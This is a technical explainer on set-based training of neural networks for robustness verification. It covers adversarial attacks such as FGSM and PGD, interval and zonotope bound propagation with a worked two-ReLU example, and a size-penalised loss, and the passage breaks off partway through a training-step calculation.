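# Set-based training of neural networks for formal robustness verification

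## Perturbed inputs, attacks and proofs of robustness

Set-based training trains neural networks to keep giving correct answers when their inputs change slightly, and makes this robustness quick for a computer to prove. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights according to its error on single examples. Set-based training passes a whole set of slightly altered versions of each example through the network, computes a set certain to contain every resulting output, and penalises the network when that set is large. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), of the Technical University of Munich, proposed the method in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* for safety-critical uses such as vehicle control, where inputs come from noisy sensors.

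The networks in question compute their output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every coordinate. The usual choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A classifier ends with one number per class, the logits, and predicts the class with the largest logit. For an input $x$ whose correct class is $y$, the margin is the correct logit minus its strongest rival:

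$$m(x) = f(x)_y - \max_{i \neq y} f(x)_i$$

A positive margin means a correct classification.

### Small changes and wrong answers

A classifier can be right on nearly every test image and still have margins that turn negative after a change nobody can see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph by shifting its pixel values by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They attribute the effect to many small changes adding up in high dimensions. If each of the $n$ inputs to a weighted sum moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon a n$, where $a$ is the average size of the weights. This growth is large when $n$ is large. The explanation holds for one linear layer but is less well supported for whole networks.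 *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial counterpart usually lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more along the attack direction than along random ones.

The perturbation set fixes which changes count. In most of this literature it is a box of radius $\varepsilon$ around the input, also called an $\ell_\infty$ ball:

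$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every coordinate } j\}$$

Common radii are 0.1 or 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1) and 2/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). A network is robust at $x$ if the margin is positive everywhere in the box.

Three percentages describe a classifier's performance on test data. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that it classifies correctly. Attack accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a search for harmful perturbations, and verified accuracy is the share for which a program proves correct classification over the entire perturbation set. The true robust accuracy is at most the attack accuracy, because an attack may miss harmful perturbations but any misclassification it finds is real. It is at least the verified accuracy, because a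 sound verifier never certifies a vulnerable case, though it may fail to certify a robust one.

The gap between attack accuracy and verified accuracy can be very large. Koller and colleagues trained digit classifiers with TRADES, which uses attacks during training. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attack accuracy was 98.4%, but a quick proof method verified 0%. From these two results alone, we know only that the true robust accuracy is between 0% and 98.4%.

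### Searching for the worst input

Training minimises a loss $L$. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave robust training its standard form by replacing the loss at each example with the worst loss in its perturbation set:

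$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Computing the inner maximum exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so every practical method replaces it with something else.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the loss as linear near $x$. A shift $\delta$ then raises the loss by $\delta \cdot \nabla_x L$. With each coordinate limited to $\varepsilon$, the best choice is to move every coordinate the full distance in the direction of its gradient's sign:

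$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y))$$

FGSM needs only one gradient computation. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the digits that Goodfellow and colleagues altered with it. Random noise is a poor substitute because on average it has no component along the gradient. Networks trained on noisy digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of the FGSM versions.

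Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputing the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ clips any coordinate outside the box back to its edge. The search usually starts from a random point in the box, and an attacker can restart it many times and keep the best result.

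Adversarial training uses these searches inside the training loop. At each step, the attack runs against the current network, and the weights are then updated to reduce the loss on the inputs it found. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and FGSM losses equal weight, and the error on FGSM digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Part of this improvement came from testing with the same attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that at large radii a network can overfit to the narrow range of inputs that FGSM produces and have no resistance to PGD, so they trained against PGD instead. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies following the gradient at the worst input if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum, so the case for their procedure rests on experiments, in which the adversarial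 loss fell steadily during training.

TRADES starts from a decomposition. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into the ordinary error and a boundary error, the share of correctly classified inputs that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. The training loss has a term for each:

$$L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(f(x), f(x'))$$

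The second term compares the network's output at $x$ with its output elsewhere in the box, without using the label, and so penalises changes in the output. A PGD search approximates the maximum. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On CIFAR-10, raising this weight from 0.1 to 5 increased attack accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network, TRADES reached 56.6% attack accuracy, against 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' method, but its clean accuracy was about two points lower.

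Researchers disagree about whether making a classifier robust must reduce its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a line cut into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ that alternate between two classes. The classifier with no clean errors fails everywhere under perturbation, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without perturbation. In this example the two classes touch. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in the position paper *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, point out that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when inputs of different classes lie at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, as they do in standard image datasets. Training may not find such a classifier, however, and the CIFAR-10 figures suggest that robustness does reduce accuracy in practice.

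### Why a failed attack proves nothing

PGD increases the loss from its starting point and can stop at a local maximum. The accuracy measured under attack depends on how much computation the attack uses. At a radius of 8/255, one CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. However, when they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, it ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist.

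Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the network robust. Zhang and colleagues list five such defences for CIFAR-10. Under a stronger attack published in 2018, the defended networks' accuracies were between 0% and 15%.

### What makes proof hard

A proof has to show that the smallest margin in the box is positive. Every ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, returning zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a single linear function, and linear programming can find the smallest margin efficiently. However, $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ combinations of states. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network had only 300 ReLUs, but that allows about $10^{90}$ combinations. The Reluplex algorithm delays splitting into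 cases for as long as it can, though *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that its worst case is still exponential.

Cleverer programming is unlikely to remove this difficulty, because the problem is NP-hard: a fast method for it would also be a fast method for a huge family of problems for which nobody knows one. Katz and colleagues argued this by building logic out of ReLUs. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause offers three alternatives. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The expression

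$$1 - \max(0,\, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

equals 1 if at least one alternative holds and 0 if none does. Adding up $k$ such clause nodes gives $k$ only when every clause holds, so deciding whether the network can output $k$ decides the logical puzzle. A further group of ReLUs confines the continuous inputs to values near 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the original proof and repaired them. They showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output.

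They also showed that it becomes solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular network can still be easy to verify. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign across the whole perturbation set is linear there and needs no case distinction. A network with few undecided ReLUs around typical inputs is therefore far easier to verify than its size suggests, and training can influence how many are undecided.

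### Incomplete and complete verifiers

An incomplete verifier computes an enclosure instead of checking cases separately. An enclosure is a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can give on the perturbation set, and it is often a zonotope (a centre plus a list of weighted directions). If every point in the enclosure corresponds to the correct class, the network is robust at that input. If any point corresponds to a wrong class, the result is inconclusive, because that point may be a real output or may have been added by the approximation. The computation takes polynomial time. Fast-verified accuracy is the verified accuracy achieved with a single pass of this kind, without splitting the problem.

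A complete verifier, given enough time, always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Most use branch and bound. The verifier first computes a bound on the margin that is quick to compute. If that is inconclusive, it splits the problem in two on an undecided ReLU, with the ReLU active in one subproblem and inactive in the other. Each subproblem is closer to linear, so its bounds are tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has ruled out misclassification in every branch or found a real one. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as a branch-and-bound method too.

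Koller and colleagues needed about 30 minutes to check 10,000 digits with one zonotope pass each, while the complete verification runs they cite for other MNIST networks took up to 34 hours. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that complete verifiers still fail on hard cases within reasonable limits on computation.

### Preparing a network for its proof

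Mangal and colleagues argue that training a network only for accuracy and leaving the proof for later wastes the main advantage available, which is control over the weights. A loose but fast verifier fails on an arbitrary network but can succeed on one trained to keep its bounds tight. Speed matters most after deployment, when a system may have to check each input as it arrives and refuse those it cannot certify. They cite a small adversarially trained network on which leading verifiers needed up to five minutes per input and even then finished on at most 80% of cases. They prefer training that limits how fast the output can change anywhere (its Lipschitz constant), so their paper supports training networks for verification in general, not set propagation in particular. However, Kaulen and colleagues observe that networks trained for certification generally do far worse on clean data than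 conventionally trained ones.

A more basic objection is that the perturbation set does not match real attacks. Real attackers put stickers on road signs or wear patterned glasses, and they need not keep every pixel within 2/255 of its original value. Using the box also means assuming that the attacker has complete control over the input, which few have. Mangal and colleagues answer that robustness to tiny changes is a minimum requirement, since a network that fails it can hardly be safe against larger ones. They add that similarity of meaning has no formal definition on which to base a proof, and that the same methods extend to some other changes, for instance by bounding the angle of a rotation instead of the pixels. This reply justifies robustness to small changes as a necessary condition, but a certified image classifier may still be vulnerable to stickers. The objection is much weaker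 for a controller that reads sensors with a known maximum error, because the box then describes the actual disturbance.

Set-based training is meant to produce networks that are easier to verify and more accurate under perturbation, but whether each claim holds can depend on which training method it is compared with. Ordinary training is a weak baseline. A conventionally trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues dropped from 99.2% to 6.4% accuracy under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Adversarial training can produce networks that are accurate under attack but, as the TRADES result shows, leave a fast verifier unable to prove any robustness. The closest alternative is bound-based training, such as interval bound propagation, which also aims at networks that are easy to verify and does so by minimising a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss.

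## How a set of inputs is carried through a network

A perturbation set contains infinitely many inputs, so a program can't run them through a network one at a time. A verifier instead describes the whole set with a finite list of numbers. For each layer in turn, it computes a new set that contains everything the layer can produce from the previous one. The last set therefore contains every output the network can produce from the perturbation set, and is called an enclosure of those outputs. This approach comes from abstract interpretation, a technique developed in the 1970s to prove properties of ordinary programs. The tightness of the enclosure depends mainly on the shape of the sets. Intervals require the least computation. Set-based training uses zonotopes, which require more computation but usually fit more tightly.

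A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two units in its running example. Here $h_1$ is the logit of the correct class and $h_2$ is the logit of the only other class, so the margin is $m = h_1 - h_2$. At the input $(1,\ 0.5)$, the logits are 1.5 and 0.5, so the margin is 1.

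As long as $x_1 + x_2$ stays positive, the margin equals the smaller of $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_2$. Over a box of radius $\varepsilon$ around the input, the minimum of $x_1 + x_2$ is $1.5 - 2\varepsilon$ and the minimum of $2x_2$ is $1 - 2\varepsilon$. The smallest margin is therefore exactly $1 - 2\varepsilon$, and the network is robust for every radius below 0.5. A verifier with a loose enclosure can prove robustness only up to some smaller radius.

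### Intervals and lost dependencies

Interval propagation keeps a lower and an upper limit for each unit. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each box as a centre $c$ and a vector of radii $r$. A layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns them into

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values are necessary because a negative weight swaps the two ends of an interval. ReLU, tanh and the logistic sigmoid never decrease, so for these functions it is enough to apply the function to both ends. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

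At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the inputs lie in $[0.8, 1.2]$ and $[0.3, 0.7]$. Their sum lies in $[1.1, 1.9]$ and their difference in $[0.1, 0.9]$. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a margin in $[1.1 - 0.9,\ 1.9 - 0.1] = [0.2, 1.8]$, which proves robustness because every value in it is positive.

At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the sum lies in $[0.7, 2.3]$ and the difference in $[-0.3, 1.3]$, which the ReLU cuts to $[0, 1.3]$. Subtracting these intervals bounds the margin by $[0.7 - 1.3,\ 2.3 - 0] = [-0.6, 2.3]$. The proof fails because this interval includes negative values, although the margin's true range is $[0.2, 1.8]$.

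The value $-0.6$ comes from combining $h_1 = 0.7$ with $h_2 = 1.3$. The first requires $x_1 = 0.6$ and the second $x_1 = 1.4$, so no single input produces both. Interval arithmetic allows the combination because it stores a range for each unit and nothing about how the units vary together. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives a simpler example, in which $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ in $[-2, 2]$, although the answer is always zero.

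Interval bounds lose precision even before a ReLU is applied. If a layer computes the sum and difference of two inputs that range over intervals of equal width, the possible output pairs form a square standing on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has twice its area. In a larger network, all the units of a layer share the same inputs, and the loss recurs at every layer. Interval bounds for deep networks therefore often become too wide to be useful, unless training has adapted the weights to them.

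Dependencies can also be lost when describing the input set. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) verified a radio receiver whose neural network rebuilds an image from transmitted symbols. An error in the receiver's phase estimate rotates all the symbols by the same angle, but separate intervals for the symbols allow each to rotate by a different angle. Describing the shared rotation with two numbers instead lowered the median guaranteed limit on the reconstruction error from 0.46 to 0.27 for the largest network.

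Gowal and colleagues recover some of the lost dependencies at the output. They combine the last weight matrix with the subtraction that defines the margin and then apply interval arithmetic once, instead of bounding each logit and subtracting the bounds. If a hidden unit raises both logits equally, its contribution cancels out. Interval arithmetic still loses the dependencies in the earlier layers.

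### Zonotopes

A zonotope in $n$ dimensions consists of a centre $c$ and $q$ generators, the columns of a matrix $G$:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \beta_j\, G_{(\cdot,j)} \ :\ -1 \le \beta_j \le 1 \,\Big\}$$

Each weight $\beta_j$ varies freely between $-1$ and 1, but one choice of weights fixes all the coordinates. If two coordinates both depend on $\beta_1$, they change together. Zonotopes therefore keep dependencies between coordinates that intervals lose. With one generator, the set is a line segment. With two, it is usually a parallelogram, and further generators add more pairs of parallel sides. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* traces the use of zonotopes in verification to Antoine Girard's 2005 work on systems that mix continuous and discrete behaviour, and their first use on neural networks to 2018.

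The box of radius $\varepsilon$ around an input $x$ is a zonotope with centre $x$ and one generator of length $\varepsilon$ along each coordinate axis. A linear layer acts on it without any error:

$$W\mathcal{Z} + b \ =\ \text{the zonotope with centre } Wc + b \text{ and generators } WG$$

To read off the range of coordinate $i$, set every weight to whichever end of $[-1, 1]$ pushes that coordinate furthest. The result is the interval hull, the smallest upright box around the zonotope:

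$$\Big[\, c_i - \sum_j |G_{ij}|,\ \ c_i + \sum_j |G_{ij}| \,\Big]$$

In the example at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the inputs are $x_1 = 1 + 0.2\beta_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5 + 0.2\beta_2$. The layer produces

$$x_1 + x_2 = 1.5 + 0.2\beta_1 + 0.2\beta_2, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = 0.5 + 0.2\beta_1 - 0.2\beta_2$$

The inputs to the two ReLUs again have ranges $[1.1, 1.9]$ and $[0.1, 0.9]$, so both ReLUs leave them unchanged. When we subtract, the two $\beta_1$ terms cancel and the margin is $1 + 0.4\beta_2$. Its exact range is $[0.6, 1.4]$, which is half as wide as the range we got with intervals.

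### Enclosing a ReLU

A ReLU whose input range $[l, u]$ lies on one side of zero is linear over the whole set, so it adds no error. When the range crosses zero, the graph of the ReLU has a corner inside the range, and no zonotope can follow it exactly. The verifier then replaces the function with a sloping line plus a band wide enough to cover the error:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \in \lambda x + \mu + \mu\,\beta_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u - l)}$$

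The slope $\lambda$ is that of the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph over $[l, u]$. The difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \lambda x$ is zero at $x = 0$ and rises linearly to $-ul/(u-l)$ at both $l$ and $u$, so it stays within a band of that height. The centre shifts by half the height of the band, and a new generator of the same size, with its own weight $\beta_{\text{new}}$, covers the band. The relaxation error is the extra size that the band adds to the enclosure.

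At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the sum is $1.5 + 0.4\beta_1 + 0.4\beta_2$, with range $[0.7, 2.3]$, so the first ReLU changes nothing. The difference is $0.5 + 0.4\beta_1 - 0.4\beta_2$, with range $[-0.3, 1.3]$. The second ReLU therefore needs a band, with

$$\lambda = \frac{1.3}{1.6} = 0.8125, \qquad \mu = \frac{0.39}{3.2} \approx 0.122$$

Scaling the difference by $\lambda$ and adding the band gives

$$h_2 \in 0.528 + 0.325\beta_1 - 0.325\beta_2 + 0.122\beta_3$$

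Subtracting this from $h_1$, we obtain

$$m \in 0.972 + 0.075\beta_1 + 0.725\beta_2 - 0.122\beta_3$$

The absolute values of the coefficients sum to 0.922, so the margin lies in about $[0.05, 1.89]$. The lower bound is barely above zero, but that is enough for the proof to succeed where intervals failed. Most of the $\beta_1$ term has cancelled, and the remainder and the new generator account for the gap between 0.05 and the true minimum of 0.2.

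Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) introduced this enclosure with their verifier DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. Other slopes between 0 and 1 are also sound if the band is wide enough, but Singh and colleagues proved that a slope of $u/(u-l)$ gives the band with the smallest area in the plot of output against input. In the example, a slope of 0 lowers the bound on the margin to $-0.6$, and a slope of 1 lowers it to $-0.1$. The smallest area at one unit does not guarantee the smallest enclosure at the output. Singh and colleagues considered minimising the volume of the full zonotope instead, but rejected this because it would take too much computation.

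A zonotope can be looser than an interval for a single neuron. The zonotope enclosure of $h_2$ has the range $[-0.24, 1.3]$, whereas interval arithmetic gives the correct lower bound of zero. The tightest convex shape around a ReLU's graph is a triangle, but finding a range under such constraints requires solving a linear program. In the example, a triangle would not improve the smallest margin, because that margin is determined by the upper edge, which is the same for the triangle and the zonotope's band.

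### Tanh and the sigmoid

Controllers often use smooth functions such as tanh, which are curved everywhere and so produce an error on any range with positive width. Koller and colleagues use the same construction for these. For an increasing function $\phi$ on $[l, u]$ they take the slope

$$s = \frac{\phi(u) - \phi(l)}{u - l}$$

and then look for the largest and smallest values of $\phi(x) - sx$. These can occur only at the ends of the range or where the derivative of $\phi$ equals $s$. The derivative of tanh is $1 - \tanh^2(x)$, and solving for $x$ gives two candidates:

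$$x = \pm\tanh^{-1}\!\big(\sqrt{1 - s}\big)$$

The logistic sigmoid has slope $s$ at $\pm 2\tanh^{-1}(\sqrt{1 - 4s})$. The program evaluates the error at $l$, at $u$, and at any of these points between them. Earlier methods sampled the function and fitted polynomials, which is too slow to repeat at every training step.

DeepZ's rule for S-shaped functions uses the smaller of the slopes at the two ends. On $[-1, 1]$, this gives tanh a slope of 0.42 and a band of $\pm 0.34$. Koller and colleagues' rule gives a slope of 0.76 and a band of $\pm 0.08$. They proved that the area of their band is never larger than DeepZ's. However, DeepZ's enclosure keeps the output within its true range of $\pm 0.76$, whereas theirs extends to $\pm 0.84$. The narrower band is therefore useful when later layers can use the dependency between input and output.

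### The final check

After the last layer, the verifier compares the enclosure with the unsafe set, which contains every output where some wrong class has a larger logit than the correct class $y$. The proof succeeds if the two sets have no point in common. For a zonotope, the check takes one line of arithmetic per rival class $k$:

$$c_y - c_k - \sum_j |G_{yj} - G_{kj}| > 0$$

The formula subtracts the generators of the two logits before taking absolute values, so shared terms can cancel. If we instead read off the range of each logit at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and subtracted the ranges, the smallest margin would be $0.7 - 1.3 = -0.6$, the same as with intervals.

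An overlap with the unsafe set leaves the question open. At $\varepsilon = 0.45$, the input to the second ReLU ranges over $[-0.4, 1.4]$. The slope falls to 0.778 and $\mu$ rises to 0.156, which gives

$$m \in 0.956 + 0.1\beta_1 + 0.8\beta_2 - 0.156\beta_3$$

The lower limit is $-0.1$, so the proof fails. The true minimum at this radius is still 0.1, and the network is robust.

The false alarm occurs because the enclosure reaches $-0.1$ when $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = -1$ and $\beta_3 = 1$. These values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ correspond to the input $(0.55,\ 0.05)$, which the network classifies correctly, with $h_1 = 0.6$ and $h_2 = 0.5$. The enclosure contains $h_2 = 0.7$ for this input only because setting $\beta_3 = 1$ moves $h_2$ to the top of the error band.

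*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) turns this into a search for real errors. When the check is inconclusive, the verifier takes the most unsafe point of the enclosure, drops the weights that belong to error bands, and runs the network on the input that remains. If the network misclassifies that input, it is a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, this search found errors in 647 cases within 50 rounds, compared with 257 for FGSM.

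For the small network with $\varepsilon = 0.45$, one split on the second ReLU is enough. If that ReLU is active, the margin is $2x_2$, which is at least 0.1. If it is inactive, the margin is $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0.6. The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

### Why wider sets make proofs fail

| Radius ε | True margin | Intervals | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
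| 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | −0.6 to 2.3 | 0.05 to 1.89 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 to 1.9 | −0.8 to 2.4 | −0.1 to 2.01 |

At radius $\varepsilon$, the true minimum is $1 - 2\varepsilon$ and the interval lower bound is $1 - 4\varepsilon$, which reaches zero at a radius of 0.25. The zonotope bound equals the true minimum up to the same radius, where the second ReLU's input range first reaches zero. Beyond that radius, the zonotope bound is $1.25 - 3\varepsilon$, which reaches zero at about 0.417. Between 0.417 and 0.5, the network is robust, but a single zonotope pass cannot prove it.

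The size of the error at one ReLU depends on the centre $p$ and the radius $r$ of its input range. Substituting $l = p - r$ and $u = p + r$ into the formula for $\mu$ gives

$$\mu = \frac{r^2 - p^2}{4r} \quad \text{if } r > |p|, \qquad \text{and zero otherwise}$$

A range of radius 0.8 centred on 0.5 adds an error of 0.122. The same range would add 0.2 if centred on zero and nothing if centred on 0.8. Narrower ranges reduce the error because fewer of them cross zero and those that do need smaller bands. The error compounds with depth because each new generator passes through the remaining weight matrices and widens the ranges of later units, which may then cross zero and add their own bands.

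Singh and colleagues' results on real networks fit this account. On a convolutional digit classifier with 34,688 hidden units, DeepZ verified 97% of the test images at a radius of 0.1, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. The average time per image rose from 5 to 17 seconds because more units crossed zero and added generators. Some of the failed verifications may reflect real vulnerabilities, because larger boxes also contain more inputs that the network misclassifies.

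A network with small sets is easier to verify, which is why set-based training adds a penalty on the size of the output enclosure. Size matters only relative to the margin, though. Halving all the weights and constants of the last layer halves the enclosure but also halves the margin at the centre, so the result of the final check doesn't change. To make a proof easier, training has to shrink the enclosure relative to the margin or move the ranges of hidden units away from zero.

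### What the computation costs

A linear layer multiplies its weight matrix by the whole generator matrix. Koller and colleagues show that one pass takes $O(n^2 q \kappa)$ time, where $n$ is the number of units in the widest layer, $q$ the number of generators and $\kappa$ the number of layers. An ordinary pass takes $O(n^2\kappa)$ time, so carrying a zonotope multiplies the bound by $q$. The input contributes one generator per coordinate and each nonlinear unit can add one more, so $q$ is at most the number of inputs plus the number of units.

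This limit can be large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and Gowal and colleagues count about 47,000 hidden units in a six-layer design that Koller and colleagues also use. A single set could therefore need around 50,000 generators, although ReLUs whose inputs keep the same sign across the set effectively add none. DeepZ needed 133 seconds per image on an ordinary processor for a larger digit classifier with 88,500 hidden units. However, the steps are mostly matrix operations that a graphics processor can perform on many inputs at once.

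Strict proofs also have to allow for rounding. The formulas above assume exact real numbers, but computers round nearly every operation, so a margin of 0.0000001 could be caused by rounding alone. DeepZ rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. The verifier PyRAT does the same in its sound mode, but according to Lemesle and colleagues, that mode does not run on graphics processors, and users can switch it off to save time.

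Training repeats the computation for every example at every step, so Koller and colleagues reduce the number of generators in two ways. First, they carry the error bands forward as intervals and add them to the zonotope at the end. The result is still a valid enclosure, but errors from different units can no longer cancel. Second, they can replace the input box with a smaller zonotope whose few generators point towards perturbed inputs found by attacks. A set with fewer generators than input coordinates cannot cover the whole box, so this method works for training but cannot prove robustness over the full perturbation set.

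## The set-based loss and its gradients

A proof fails when the output enclosure is too large relative to the margin, so set-based training makes the size of the enclosure part of the loss. For an example with target $t$ and output enclosure $\mathcal{Y}$, Koller and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(t, \mathcal{Y}) = (1-\tau)\,L(t, c) + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon}\,\|\mathcal{Y}\|_F$$

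Here $L$ is an ordinary loss such as the cross-entropy, $c$ is the centre of the enclosure, and $\|\mathcal{Y}\|_F$ is its F-radius, which measures its size. The setting $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1, and larger values put more weight on keeping the enclosure small and less on accuracy. The main experiments used $\tau = 0.1$ for MNIST and $\tau = 0.005$ for CIFAR-10.

The centre of the enclosure differs slightly from the network's output at $x$. For the small network with two ReLUs and the input $(1,\ 0.5)$, the logits are 1.5 and 0.5. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the enclosure's centre is $(1.5,\ 0.528)$, because the second ReLU's error band shifts it. Setting $\tau$ to zero therefore doesn't give ordinary training, because the accuracy term still depends on the width of the sets through their centre.

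### Measuring a zonotope's size

Computing the volume of a zonotope takes too long when it has many generators. The F-radius is much cheaper. It is the Frobenius norm of the generator matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the number of outputs $n$:

$$\|\mathcal{Y}\|_F = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} G_{ij}^2}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the example has the generator matrix

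$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.325 & -0.325 & 0.122 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first two columns come from the two inputs and the third from the error band. The squared entries add up to 0.546, so the Frobenius norm is about 0.74. Dividing by the number of outputs, two, gives an F-radius of 0.37.

The Frobenius norm is the root-mean-square distance from the centre to a point whose weights $\beta_j$ are each set to $-1$ or 1 by a coin toss. This is a typical distance, whereas a proof depends on the largest one, so the F-radius can understate the effect of many small relaxation errors. A hundred generators of length 0.01 along one axis widen a set as much as a single generator of length 1, but their Frobenius norm is a tenth as large. In the example, the error band accounts for 13% of the margin's range but less than 3% of the sum of squares.

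Dividing by $\varepsilon$ makes the penalty comparable across radii. Koller and colleagues justify the division by describing the result as the ratio of the output's F-radius to that of the input box. By their definition, the exact ratio differs by a factor of $\sqrt{n_0}$, where $n_0$ is the number of inputs. This factor is 28 for a digit with 784 pixels, but it is constant for a given dataset, so adjusting $\tau$ can absorb it.

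If no ReLU changes state within the perturbation set, the network is linear there, with slope matrix $J$. The generator matrix is then $\varepsilon J$, and the penalty becomes $\frac{\tau}{n}\|J\|_F$, where $\|J\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm of $J$. This penalty doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, only on how sensitive the outputs are to the inputs. In the example, the F-radius divided by $\varepsilon$ is 1 for every $\varepsilon$ up to 0.25. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ it falls to 0.92, even though the enclosure now includes a relaxation error, because the enclosure replaces the second ReLU's slope of 1 with 0.8125, which reduces the sum of squares by more than the error adds. The penalty therefore mainly measures sensitivity, and only indirectly the looseness of the enclosure.

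### The gradient of the F-radius

The F-radius doesn't depend on the centre, so its gradient with respect to $c$ is zero. For the generators, differentiating the square root gives

$$\frac{\partial \|\mathcal{Y}\|_F}{\partial G} = \frac{G}{n\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^2}} = \frac{G}{n^2\,\|\mathcal{Y}\|_F}$$

Koller and colleagues print $n$ instead of $n^2$ in the last denominator. The two are equal for a network with one output. For ten classes, the printed gradient is ten times too large. Its direction is still correct, so the error has the same effect as a heavier penalty.

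The gradient is a multiple of $G$, which in the example is $0.68\,G$. If training could move the generators directly, a step of size 0.1 along the negative gradient would shrink every entry by 6.8%, so the set would keep its shape and contract towards its centre. The entries 0.4, 0.325 and 0.122 would become 0.373, 0.303 and 0.114.

### One training step

The generators depend on the weights, so training can change them only by updating the weights. Each training step therefore has to compute how each weight affects the enclosure. The following figures are for the example at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ with $\tau = 0.1$.

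The forward pass computes the enclosure and stores the centre and generators at every layer. The cross-entropy at the centre is 0.321 and the F-radius is 0.369, so the loss is $0.9 \times 0.321 + 0.25 \times 0.369 = 0.381$.

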